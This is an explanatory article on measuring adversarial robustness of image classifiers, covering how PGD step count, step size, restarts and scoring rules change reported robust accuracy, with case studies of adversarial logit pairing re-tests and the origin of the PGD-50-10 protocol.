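# Measuring Adversarial Robustness with PGD-50: How the Number of Attack Steps Changes the Result

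## Robust accuracy and the PGD attack

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, within a stated limit, to make the classifier mislabel it. The change is usually too faint for a person to notice. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly after an attack has searched for such a change to each one. It depends on the attack as well as the classifier, because a less thorough search finds fewer of these changes and so gives a higher robust accuracy.

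Researchers in fast adversarial training, which tries to make networks robust without much computation, usually measure robustness using projected gradient descent (PGD) with 50 steps, often repeated from 10 random starting points. The public leaderboard RobustBench instead uses AutoAttack, a stronger fixed set of four attacks. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) reports both PGD and AutoAttack figures for more than twenty fast training methods.

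### The budget

Much of this work uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, including 10,000 for testing. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the classifier receives 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. The perturbation budget, epsilon (ε), limits how much an attack may change these numbers. Under the l-infinity norm, the limit applies to each number separately. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) explain in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that the attacker cannot modify any individual pixel by more than ε. The usual budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, so a value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128, and all 3,072 values may change at once.

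Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a linear model to explain how many imperceptible changes to an image can add up to a large change in the model's output. A linear model's score is a weighted sum of its inputs. If it has n inputs and its weights have average magnitude m, shifting each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by ε·m·n. The change to each input stays at ε regardless of image size, but the effect on the score grows with n.

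Papers report clean accuracy, which is accuracy on the unaltered test images, next to robust accuracy, which is normally a good deal lower. The gap depends heavily on the budget. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) trained a small network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing, to withstand changes of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its clean accuracy was 86.0%, and its robust accuracy was 73.0% at a budget of 0.1 and 8.4% at 0.2.

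### FGSM, PGD and adversarial training

All the attacks here use the network's gradients. A loss function L(θ, x, y) is small when a network with weights θ gives the correct label y a high probability on image x, and large when it doesn't. Ordinary training lowers the loss by changing θ, while an attacker keeps θ fixed and raises the loss by changing x. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image, ∇ₓL, has one entry for each of the image's 3,072 values, and the sign of an entry shows whether increasing or decreasing that value raises the loss.

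The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one step of full size in that direction:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here δ is the change to the image. Taking the sign keeps only the direction of the slope for each value, not its steepness, so every value with a non-zero gradient moves by the whole budget. This is the best possible attack on a linear model. For other models, its effectiveness depends on how close the loss is to linear. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, give the condition that the gradient must stay constant throughout the budget. If the gradient changes along the way, a single long step may overshoot the point where the network fails.

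PGD takes many smaller steps and computes the gradient afresh at each one:

δₜ₊₁ = clip(δₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + δₜ, y)), −ε, +ε)

The step size α is how far each step moves every value. The "projection" in the name is the clipping, which moves any value outside the budget back to the nearest edge. Implementations also keep the pixels within the valid range for an image. The search may start at the original image (δ₀ = 0) or at a random point inside the budget. A random restart repeats the whole attack from a new random point, and the image counts as robust only if every run fails.

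Andriushchenko and Flammarion use the name PGD-50-10 for an attack with 50 steps and 10 restarts, a setting they took from *Fast Is Better than Free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020). Their step size is ε/4, or 2/255 at the usual CIFAR-10 budget. The name PGD-50 gives only the number of steps, and neither name includes the step size, which also matters.

The same machinery also trains networks. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out the goal as a min-max problem:

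min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E is the average over images and their labels. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the worst change to each image, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the changed images. Adversarial training approximates this by attacking each batch of training images and then updating the weights on the results, so the adversarial examples are always made against the current network. Mądry and colleagues used PGD with 7 steps for their CIFAR-10 network. Fast adversarial training uses one step or very few, and risks catastrophic overfitting, in which the network suddenly loses its robustness to multi-step attacks while still resisting the attack used in training.

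### A one-pixel example

In a simplified example, only one value in the image matters, and the budget allows it to change by up to 8 in either direction. The loss rises smoothly to a single peak at a change of +3, and the model misclassifies the image only when the change is between +2.5 and +3.5. An adversarial example exists within the budget, so the image is not robust.

At 0 the loss increases to the right, so FGSM jumps to 8 and fails, because the model is correct there. PGD from 0 with step size 2 moves to 2, where the loss still increases to the right, and then to 4, which is past the peak. The gradient there sends it back to 2, and it alternates between 2 and 4 no matter how many steps it takes. With step size 1, PGD from 0 moves to 1, 2 and then 3, where it succeeds. With step size 2 and a starting point of 0.7, it succeeds on the first step, at 2.7.

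| Attack | Positions after each step | Finds an error? | Position after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from 0 | 8 | No | – |
| PGD from 0, step size 2 | 2, 4, 2, 4, … | No | 4 |
| PGD from 0, step size 1 | 1, 2, 3, 3, … | Yes, on step 3 | 3 |
| PGD from 0.7, step size 2 | 2.7, 4.7, 2.7, … | Yes, on step 1 | 4.7 |

Step count, step size and starting point are separate settings, and a generous value for one doesn't make up for a bad value of another. Carlini and colleagues advise doubling the number of steps and confirming that the attack does not succeed more often. The run that alternates between 2 and 4 passes this check, although it never reaches the error region. They also advise trying other step sizes and starting from random offsets, with at least 10 starting points, a number that earlier work had found effective. In this example, random starts correct the evaluation. With step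 size 2, the attack can only visit points that differ from its start by a multiple of 2, and exactly half of all starts in the budget lead into the error region, so ten random starts all miss it about once in a thousand times.

The number of steps does matter until the attack has taken enough of them to cover the distance it needs to. Crossing the whole budget from −8 to 8 takes eight steps of size 2. Fifty such steps cover more than six times that distance, whereas fifty steps of size 0.1 would move the value by at most 5. In a real image, the gradient for each value also depends on the current values of the other 3,071, so the attack is less likely than in this example to settle into an exact two-point cycle, and extra steps can keep finding stronger perturbations.

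Mądry and colleagues varied steps and restarts separately on a network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. With a single start, increasing the steps from 40 to 100 lowered robust accuracy from 93.2% to 91.8%. Using 20 restarts of 40 steps lowered it to 90.4%, and 20 restarts of 100 steps lowered it to 89.3%. Adding restarts therefore reduced accuracy more than adding steps did, but it took 800 gradients per image instead of 100. On CIFAR-10 they changed only the number of steps. Robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20.

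*Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika, 2019) reports a CIFAR-10 model that scored 57.4% under the paper's standard attack and 57.2% under 100 steps with no restarts, so the attack appeared to have converged. An outside evaluator, Marius Mosbach, then ran 100 steps with 1,000 restarts and got 52.9%. He used only 1,000 test images, so sampling error could explain some of the gap, but the standard error at that size is about 1.6 points and the gap is over 4.

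This is in slight tension with another finding by Mądry and colleagues. They ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much better maxima. Both results can hold because accuracy counts each image as either right or wrong. When an image lies close to the decision boundary, a small difference in loss between two starts is enough to change how it is counted.

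### Why the figure is an upper bound

A successful attack proves that an image is not robust, because anyone can check that the altered image lies within the budget and that the classifier gets it wrong. A failed attack proves very little, since the search may have missed an adversarial example, as FGSM did above. The only error an attack can make is to count a vulnerable image as robust, so robust accuracy under any attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, the share of images for which no adversarial example exists within the budget.

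Exhaustive search cannot find the true robust accuracy. Even with only whole-number changes, each of the 3,072 values in an image has up to 17 settings, so the number of combinations has nearly 3,800 digits. Andriushchenko and Flammarion note that computing the optimal adversarial example is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general. Mathematical proofs can give a lower bound on robustness, but Carlini and colleagues observed in 2019 that such methods often worked only on networks designed for them and could certify far less robustness than attacks suggested for the best other defences.

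An evaluator can lower the upper bound on robust accuracy by using more attacks. The right way to combine them is image by image, counting an image as robust only if no attack fools it. If attack A fools images 1 to 500 out of 1,000 and attack B fools images 401 to 900, each alone gives a robust accuracy of 50%. Together they give 10%, because only 100 images withstand both. Carlini and colleagues recommend this per-example scoring for any set of attacks. Random restarts apply the same rule to repeated runs of a single attack.

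How loose the bound is depends on the network as well as the attack. In gradient masking, adversarial examples exist, but the model's gradients do not guide gradient-based attacks to them. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes this geometrically, as the gradient at the image not pointing towards the closest inputs that would fool the model. The one-pixel model does not mask its gradients, since the slope at 0 points the right way and only the step size is wrong. If the model also had a second, lower hump at −5, with a dip between the humps at +1, the slope at 0 would point left. PGD with small steps would then climb the wrong hump and stay there, and more steps or finer ones would not help. It would find the error only if it started to the right of the dip. Random restarts would soon produce such a start with one pixel, but with 3,072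 values even a thousand restarts are not guaranteed to.

Gradient masking was common among early defences. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one machine learning conference and found that seven relied on it. Their new attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. They found no sign of masking in adversarial training with PGD, which was also among the nine.

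They also listed symptoms of gradient masking: a one-step attack does better than a many-step one; an attack that never uses the gradient beats one that does; random sampling finds adversarial examples that PGD missed; a larger perturbation budget fails to raise the attack's success rate; or an attack with an unlimited budget does not always fool the model. In each case an attack does worse than it should, which suggests that its search has failed. Training can cause masking unintentionally. Carlini and colleagues warn that a weak version of adversarial training can produce a network that defeats FGSM by making the local gradient useless, so they advise against evaluating with FGSM alone, or only with the attack used in training.

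### Last iterate or any iterate

PGD with 50 steps produces 50 altered images, and an evaluator has to decide which of them count. The evaluator can check the classifier only on the final image (scoring the last iterate) or count the attack as successful if the classifier gets any of the 50 wrong (scoring any iterate).

In the one-pixel example, the run that starts at 0.7 is at 2.7 after every odd step and at 4.7 after every even step. It ends at 4.7 after 50 steps, where the model is correct, so the image counts as robust under last-iterate scoring, even though the attack reached an adversarial example 25 times. With step size 2, half of all random starts succeed if any iterate counts, but only a quarter succeed if only the last one does. Scoring only the last iterate therefore raises the chance that ten restarts all miss from 0.1% to about 5.6%.

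Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, found that PGD in four widely used attack libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks) returned the last point even when only an earlier one had worked. They call this a silent success. k-Winners-Take-All, a defence that makes the loss very jagged by keeping only the largest outputs of each layer, had a robust accuracy of 67% under 50-step PGD on 100 test images, with a silent success rate of 23%. If that rate is out of all 100 images, counting a success at any step would alone have cut the accuracy to 44%. Pintor and colleagues reduced it to 9% by also averaging the gradient over many nearby points and running more steps. On an ordinary adversarially trained network, they found no silent successes with 100 steps, so the choice of scoring rule mattered little there.

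Both rules give valid upper bounds on robust accuracy. Any-iterate scoring gives the tighter bound and adds almost no computation, because the attack already runs the classifier on every intermediate image to compute the next gradient. The label PGD-50-10 does not specify which rule an evaluation used.

### What the attack costs

The natural unit of computation for a PGD evaluation is the image gradient, which is one forward and backward pass through the network for a single image. The number of image gradients is the number of images times steps times restarts. On the CIFAR-10 test set, PGD-50-10 takes 10,000 × 50 × 10 = 5 million image gradients. A single 10-step run takes 100,000, a fiftieth as many.

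An evaluator can reduce this computation by dropping each image as soon as the attack succeeds on it. Images on which the attack fails still need all 500 gradients, so evaluating a network with 45% robust accuracy still takes more than 2.25 million gradients.

The computation needed for attack steps is a bigger problem in training. Wong and colleagues estimate that adversarial training with N attack steps is typically N times slower than standard training. One pass through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images with a 10-step attack takes 500,000 attack gradients, and a full PGD-50-10 evaluation takes as many gradients as ten such passes. Running that evaluation after every pass to monitor a network's progress would take far longer than the training itself, so researchers may be tempted to use a shorter attack. An attacker has no such reason to stop early. Carlini and colleagues point out that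 few reasonable threat models allow an attacker 100 steps of gradient descent but not 1,000.

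## Adversarial logit pairing, tested with few steps and then with many

By early 2018, adversarial training with PGD had worked on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but nobody had shown that it worked on ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. That March, *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) reported that adversarial training alone gave a robust accuracy of only 3.9% on ImageNet. Adding a new term to the training loss, called adversarial logit pairing (ALP), raised it to 27.9%. These figures came from attacks of at most 10 steps. By the summer, a group at MIT had run PGD for up to 1,000 steps on a network from the project's code release and measured an accuracy of 0.6%.

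### The pairing term

A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each class and picks the class with the highest. Ordinary adversarial training pushes the network to give an altered image the correct label. ALP also pushes the whole list of logits for the altered image towards the list for the original. For a batch of m images xᵢ with adversarial versions x̃ᵢ, the loss is

J(θ) + λ · (1/m) · Σᵢ D(f(xᵢ), f(x̃ᵢ))

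J is the adversarial training loss, f(x) is the list of logits, D is the sum of squared differences between two lists, and λ is the weight on the pairing term. J includes both clean and adversarial images, whereas Mądry and colleagues trained on adversarial images alone.

Suppose a network gives a photograph of a cat the logits 8 for cat and 3 for dog, and gives the adversarial version 5 and 4.5. The network labels both pictures correctly, but D is 3² + 1.5² = 11.25, so training keeps pulling the two sets of logits together. Kannan and colleagues argued that without this term the network has no way to learn that an altered picture is closer to the cat it came from than to any other cat. They hoped the pairing would make the network favour meaningful features, such as the position of the ears.

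All their ImageNet attacks were targeted, meaning the attacker chooses a wrong class and tries to make the network output it. An untargeted attack succeeds with any error. They chose targeted attacks on the advice of Athalye and colleagues, who thought untargeted errors on ImageNet were uninformative because many are only confusions between two similar dog breeds. The budget was 16/255, twice the usual one on CIFAR-10, and no step was larger than 2/255. They ran eight kinds of attack and reported the worst result. An ordinary network scored 0.7% and the best earlier defence 1.5%. The 27.9% came from the InceptionV3 network design, and a second design, ResNet-101, reached 30.2%.

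Ten steps of 2/255 can move a pixel value by up to 20/255. That is enough to get from the original image to the edge of the budget, but not from one edge to the other, which takes 16 steps. So the attack could take very few steps in the wrong direction and still reach the edge. Kannan and colleagues warned that they had not proved that true robustness was close to the measured figure, and that others might develop attacks against their work.

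### The re-test

In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) began with the evaluation code that Kannan and colleagues had released. When they raised the number of steps from the default 20 to 100, accuracy fell significantly. They then wrote their own PGD attack and ran it until it converged or reached 1,000 steps, with the same 16/255 budget and randomly chosen target classes.

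The network still classified 0.6% of the images correctly. It assigned 98.6% to the attacker's chosen class and the remaining 0.8% to other wrong classes. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

Engstrom and colleagues also followed the attack on single images, plotting the loss after each step for the ALP network and for an ordinary one, and marking the step at which the attack succeeded. The attack needed more steps against the ALP network but eventually succeeded, and they found this to be generally true across their images. With the full number of steps, both networks had roughly 0% accuracy, so pairing had increased the number of steps needed to find adversarial examples without making them noticeably rarer.

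Their loss-surface plots suggest why. Each plot uses height to show the loss as a test image is changed in two directions, the sign of the gradient and a random direction. Around some images, the ALP network's surface was lower and bumpier than the ordinary network's.

### Why a short attack stalls

PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, not its size, so a low loss near the image would not slow it down. Bumps in the loss surface do slow it down, because they make the signs change from one step to the next. A pixel value that goes up by 2 and then down by 2 is back where it started after two steps.

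As a rough illustration, suppose a value moves in the useful direction on 60% of steps and in the wrong direction on the other 40%. With a step size of 2/255, it gains 0.4/255 per step on average. It moves about 4/255 in 10 steps and needs about 40 steps to reach the edge of a 16/255 budget. On a smooth surface, where the sign never changes, it would need only eight. If the nearest error lay 10/255 away on the bumpy surface, a 10-step attack would fail, while a 100-step attack would have more than enough steps to reach it.

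A bump can also be a true local maximum, where an attack with small steps gets stuck, as it did on the second hump in the one-pixel example. The attack then needs a new starting point or a step long enough to get past the bump.

Training may produce such a surface because there are two ways to make the pairing term small. The network can become robust, or it can become so uneven that the short attack used in training returns harmless images, whose logits already match. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, describe the second route in adversarial training with too few steps. They measure the unevenness by comparing the loss with a straight-line prediction from the gradient at the image:

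γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of | L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ·∇ₓL(x) |

If the loss is exactly linear within the budget, γ is zero and a single gradient is enough to find the worst point. On CIFAR-10, γ was around 10 in networks trained with one or two attack steps and around 0.1 in those trained with four or more. Those networks had no pairing term, so the evidence that this explanation applies to ALP is the plots and the slow attacks.

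### Steps, step size and restarts

Kannan and colleagues had also proposed two methods that take less computation because they need no attack during training. Clean logit pairing trains the model to give similar logits to two randomly chosen clean images, which usually belong to different classes. Logit squeezing penalises large logits. Both methods worked best with random noise added to the training images. On MNIST, logit squeezing had 86.4% accuracy under 40 steps of PGD.

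Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested all three methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. They trained most of the networks themselves, because Kannan and colleagues had released none for the two methods that need less computation. They evaluated each network on 1,000 images. For the attacks, they tried different step counts and step sizes, then added restarts. The perturbation budget was 76.5/255 on MNIST and 16/255 on the other datasets, and only the Tiny ImageNet attacks were targeted.

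| Network | Default attack | More and larger steps | With restarts as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet, released ALP network | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
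| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |

On MNIST, the default attack took 40 steps of 2.55/255, the longer attack took 200 steps of 50/255, and the last column used 10,000 restarts. On the other two datasets, the default attack took 10 steps of 2/255, the longer attack took 400 steps of 4/255, and the last column used 100 restarts.

On CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, the default 10-step attack overstated the robustness of the new methods enough to rank them incorrectly against adversarial training. Logit squeezing and the released ALP network each beat adversarial training under this attack but did clearly worse than it under the strongest attack.

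Restarts mattered most on MNIST, where they lowered logit squeezing's accuracy under attack from 39.0% to 5.0%. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the final loss of 10,000 runs on individual images and found some images for which only a few starting points led to a high loss. A single run of any length would usually have missed the errors on these images. Each plot marks a loss of −ln(0.1), about 2.3, above which the network must be wrong, because the correct digit has a probability below 10% and at least one of the nine others must have a higher one. The best step size on this loss surface was also about twenty times the default, which fits the idea that long steps jump over small bumps.

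ALP was more robust than related methods that need less computation. An MNIST network trained with clean images and the pairing term kept 88.9% accuracy under the strongest attack, about the same as adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 the same recipe kept 10.7%, against 7.3% for the better of two adversarially trained networks. Mosbach and colleagues left open whether such gains were real robustness or more distortion of the loss surface. Plots of the loss surface are not enough to tell, because the MNIST network had a local maximum at the input image and still withstood an attack with 10,000 restarts.

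With 200 steps and 10,000 restarts, the MNIST attack can take two million gradients for a single image. On the page for their code, *evaluating logit pairing methods*, Mosbach and colleagues invited others to find attacks that need less computation. *Square Attack* (2019) introduced a random search that alters square patches of the image and never uses a gradient. One run of at most 20,000 queries to the network reduced the MNIST logit-squeezing network's accuracy to 2.6%, lower than PGD did with all its restarts. On the CIFAR-10 version, PGD was stronger, reducing accuracy to 1.7% compared with 7.2% for Square Attack. The MNIST result is a standard symptom of gradient masking, because an attack that uses no gradients was more effective than one that relies on them.

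Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019) still defended logit squeezing. In *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, they argued that, with noise added in training, it could replace adversarial training. They estimated the smallest perturbation that changes a label as the gap between the two classes' logits divided by the size of the difference between their gradients. Shrinking every logit by the same factor shrinks both quantities equally and leaves the estimate unchanged, so squeezing helps only if it shrinks the gradient difference by a larger factor than the logit gap. They found that it did so when combined with noise. One of their MNIST networks scored 72.4% under 40 steps of PGD. Mosbach and colleagues had measured 70.6% with similar training settings, but a longer search brought that down to 5.0%, so the 40-step figure is weak evidence for the method.

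### What the number of steps accounts for

The 27.9% and 0.6% figures come from different networks, so the fall may not be due only to the increase from 10 steps to 1,000. The 27.9% came from an InceptionV3, while the page for the re-test's code, also titled *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, lists a ResNet-v2-50 working on ImageNet pictures of 64 by 64 pixels. In private correspondence, Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the re-test's result but said that the figures in their paper came from other models, which they had not released and were still investigating.

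Mosbach and colleagues point out that the re-tested network was also trained differently. It was trained on clean images plus the pairing term, whereas the paper had mainly recommended adding pairing to training on both clean and adversarial images. They trained a Tiny ImageNet network in the recommended way, and it scored 26.3% under the default attack and 13.5% under the strongest. The same training without pairing gave 25.1% and 9.4%. The unreleased ImageNet networks may therefore have had a robust accuracy above 0.6%, though a figure near 27.9% would be surprising.

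Differences in threat model explain almost none of the fall in accuracy. Both groups gave the attacker full access to the network, the same budget and a targeted goal. Making the attack untargeted lowered accuracy by only another half a point. The choice of target class had a larger effect on short attacks. On the released Tiny ImageNet network, accuracy under the default attack was 38.3% when the target was the least likely class and 31.8% when it was a random class. Under the strongest attack, the two differed by only 0.6 points.

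The targeted goal may have done more harm in training. Engstrom and colleagues objected that Kannan and colleagues had trained on targeted examples, which raise the score of one chosen wrong class, instead of the worst-case examples that the min-max problem requires. Mosbach and colleagues found some support for this objection. When they trained on half clean and half adversarial images without pairing, accuracy under their strongest attack was 17.9% with untargeted examples and 9.4% with targeted ones. When they trained only on adversarial images, targeted examples gave the higher accuracy, 16.3% compared with 12.5%, but the model trained on untargeted examples was only 19.6% accurate on clean images.

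The clearest evidence on attack settings comes from the released Tiny ImageNet network, whose accuracy under attack fell from 31.8% to 10.0% with the same weights, perturbation budget and attack goal. However, the step size doubled while the number of steps rose fortyfold. Engstrom and colleagues' first test, which went from 20 steps to 100 in the original code, better isolates the effect of the step count, but they gave no figure for the result.

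A defence on ImageNet can keep much of its accuracy as the number of attack steps grows. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) used the targeted protocol of Kannan and colleagues, with the same 16/255 budget, to test a large network trained against 30-step PGD without pairing. Accuracy was 52.5% after 10 steps and 39.2% after 2,000, with little further loss over the last thousand. The result also weakens the original case for pairing, because adversarial training alone scored 3.9% in Kannan and colleagues' paper and can evidently do far better.

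Kannan and colleagues are not known to have withdrawn the paper or published a rebuttal. Two of them, Kurakin and Goodfellow, co-wrote the 2019 guide with Carlini and others. The guide lists both re-tests among the work that exposed incorrect or incomplete evaluations, and it advises researchers to release the same model they evaluated.

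## The 2020 study that set 50 steps and 10 restarts

PGD-50-10 comes from *Fast Is Better than Free*, the 2020 paper in which Wong and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to 45% robust accuracy in about six minutes. They trained with a one-step attack, an approach researchers had long dismissed because the resulting networks failed against PGD. They therefore needed a much stronger attack for testing and ran PGD for 50 steps from each of 10 random starting points. Both numbers have precedents in earlier work and were not derived from a calculation.

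### Earlier step counts

Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network with 7 steps of 2/255, and their hardest test used 20 steps of the same size. Seven steps can move a pixel by 14/255, slightly less than the full width of the budget, while 20 steps can move it by 40/255. They stopped at 20 because other settings did not lower the accuracy significantly. They saw no benefit in restarts during training, since each image gets a new random start every time it appears. They released this network and their MNIST network and invited other researchers to attack both. The results of these public challenges later became an argument for PGD-50-10.

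Most of the computation in adversarial training goes into the attack. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method that gets the attack gradients with almost no extra computation. Ordinary training already runs a backward pass to find the gradient for the weights, and the same pass can supply the gradient for the image. The method uses both gradients to update the weights and the perturbation together. Each backward pass allows only one attack step, so the method trains on each batch m times in a row and goes through the dataset fewer times to compensate. With m = 8, training on CIFAR-10 took 785 minutes, compared with 5,418 for 7-step adversarial training.

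They tested their CIFAR-10 networks with attacks of 20 steps, 100 steps, and 20 steps from each of 10 random starts. The m = 8 network's accuracy was 46.8%, 46.2% and 46.3%, respectively. On all five robust networks in this comparison, a single 100-step run lowered accuracy more than ten 20-step runs did, and used half as many gradient computations. In Mądry and colleagues' MNIST tests, restarts had been more effective than additional steps.

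For ImageNet, Shafahi and colleagues used smaller budgets, a step size of 1/255, and 10, 50 or 100 steps. These are their results for one network design, ResNet-50:

| Training | Budget | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free, m = 2 | 2/255 | 37.01% | 36.34% | 36.25% |
| Free, m = 4 | 2/255 | 43.52% | 43.39% | 43.40% |
| Free, m = 4 | 4/255 | 32.77% | 31.88% | 31.82% |
| 2-step PGD | 4/255 | 37.17% | 36.35% | 36.32% |

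Going from 10 steps to 50 lowered accuracy by up to 0.9 points, but going from 50 to 100 changed it by less than 0.1 points. In the second row, the longer attack succeeded on about six fewer images out of 50,000, which can happen when two runs start from different random points. Shafahi and colleagues saw no meaningful drop after 50 steps and did not try more than 100.

### The protocol

For their main CIFAR-10 results, Wong and colleagues used 50 steps of size 2/255 with 10 random restarts. They described this as Shafahi and colleagues' settings, strengthened with restarts. The 50 steps most likely come from Shafahi and colleagues' ImageNet tests, because Wong and colleagues ran their own ImageNet attack from a single start to reproduce that evaluation. Shafahi and colleagues also ran 50 steps of size 2/255 on CIFAR-10, but with a budget of 30/255 and only to produce illustrations.

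If so, a step count that was sufficient on ImageNet at budgets of 2/255 and 4/255 became the usual test on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The earlier CIFAR-10 results leave some doubt about whether 50 steps are enough there. Going from 20 steps to 100 had lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 0.8 points, and Shafahi and colleagues gave no 50-step figures, so it is unclear how much of that drop came after step 50.

The test is much stronger than the training attack. In training, Wong and colleagues moved each image to a random point within the perturbation budget, took one step of 10/255 and clipped the result. Thirty passes through the training set took 3 million image gradients, two per image in each pass, one for the attack and one for the weight update. The full test takes up to 5 million, so it can require more computation than training. The researchers argued that a defender can train with a weak attack but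 that an evaluator should still use many steps and several restarts. Their experiments supported using the stronger test for evaluation, since some variants of the one-step recipe scored 0% under it.

### Baselines with weaker attacks

The main CIFAR-10 table in *Fast Is Better than Free* combines new measurements with figures from the two earlier papers. The attack differs between rows:

| Training | Steps × starts in the test | Robust accuracy | Training time |
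|---|---|---|---|
| One step from a random start | 50 × 10 | 46.06% | 12 minutes |
| Free, m = 8, as published | 20 × 10 | 46.33% | 785 minutes |
| Free, m = 8, retrained | 50 × 10 | 46.18% | 21 minutes |
| 7-step PGD, as published | 20 × 1 | 45.80% | 4,966 minutes |
| 7-step PGD, retrained | 50 × 10 | 50.69% | 69 minutes |

Wong and colleagues acknowledge in footnotes to the table that the two published figures came from different network designs and from strictly weaker attacks. The weaker attacks make the baselines look better, which puts Wong and colleagues' own method at a disadvantage. The effect is probably small, since both published networks lost about 0.6 points when Shafahi and colleagues lengthened their attack from 20 steps to 100.

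The retrained baselines affect the comparison more. Wong and colleagues trained them with the same faster learning schedule and lower-precision arithmetic as their own method, then used the same attack on all three. Free training matched one-step training, but 7-step PGD training scored 4.6 points higher, though it took more than five times as long as one-step training. The paper's claim that one-step training is as effective as PGD training therefore holds against the accuracy that Mądry and colleagues published in 2017, but not against a PGD network trained with the faster schedule.

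### One start or ten

Wong and colleagues reported ImageNet accuracy under 50 steps from one random start and from ten. The last row below is from a separate experiment, in which they trained a free network on the shorter schedule they had designed for one-step training.

| Training | Budget | One start | Ten starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 2/255 | 43.46% | 43.43% |
| Free, m = 4 | 2/255 | 43.31% | 43.28% |
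| One step | 4/255 | 30.28% | 30.18% |
| Free, m = 4 | 4/255 | 31.22% | 31.08% |
| Free, m = 3, shorter schedule | 4/255 | 28.17% | 27.08% |

For the one-step networks, nine more runs found errors on only about 15 more images out of 50,000 at the smaller budget and about 50 more at the larger one, despite using ten times the computation. This small gain suggests that these networks don't have the kind of loss surface that made restarts so important for logit squeezing on MNIST.

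The free network in the last row lost 1.1 points, and three similar networks lost between 0.6 and 0.9. An evaluator who saw only the first four rows might have dropped the restarts and overstated the robustness of these other networks. The effect of restarts depends on the network, and an evaluator can't know how large it is without running them.

### Exact verification on MNIST

Wong and colleagues expected readers to remain sceptical of networks trained with such a weak attack, so they also computed the exact robust accuracy of two small MNIST networks. One was trained with FGSM from a random start and the other with 40 steps of PGD, both against a budget of 0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

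The method was mixed-integer linear programming, which can determine whether an adversarial example exists instead of searching for one by following gradients. These networks consist of weighted sums and units that output the larger of zero and their input. Each unit is therefore either off or on, and once every unit's state is fixed, the whole network is linear. The solver treats each state as a yes-or-no variable and looks for a combination of states and pixel changes within the budget that produces a wrong label. If it rules out every combination, the image is robust.

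| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD, budget 0.1 | Exact, budget 0.1 | PGD, budget 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40-step PGD | 99.20% | 97.66% | 96.7% | 89.90% |
| One step | 99.20% | 97.53% | 96.8% | 88.77% |

At a budget of 0.1, the two networks were almost equally robust, so one-step training had produced real robustness here. The upper bound from PGD overstated robust accuracy by about 1 point for the PGD-trained network and 0.7 points for the one-step-trained network. These small errors reversed the order of the two networks, which were only about a tenth of a point apart on either measure.

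The exact figures cover only a third of the training budget, because at the full 0.3 the problem was too large to solve in a reasonable time. A larger budget lets more units switch between off and on, so the solver has more combinations to rule out. The same difficulty prevented Wong and colleagues from verifying any network for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. The only direct check on their protocol therefore comes from small networks, an easy dataset and a small budget, where any attack has fewer adversarial examples to find.

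### Why other researchers adopted it

Andriushchenko and Flammarion used PGD-50-10 throughout their 2020 study of fast adversarial training. They justified this by noting that, on the public challenges Mądry and colleagues had set up, PGD with many steps and restarts came within 2 percentage points of the best submitted attacks, even after years of attempts by other researchers, some using attacks designed for those particular networks.

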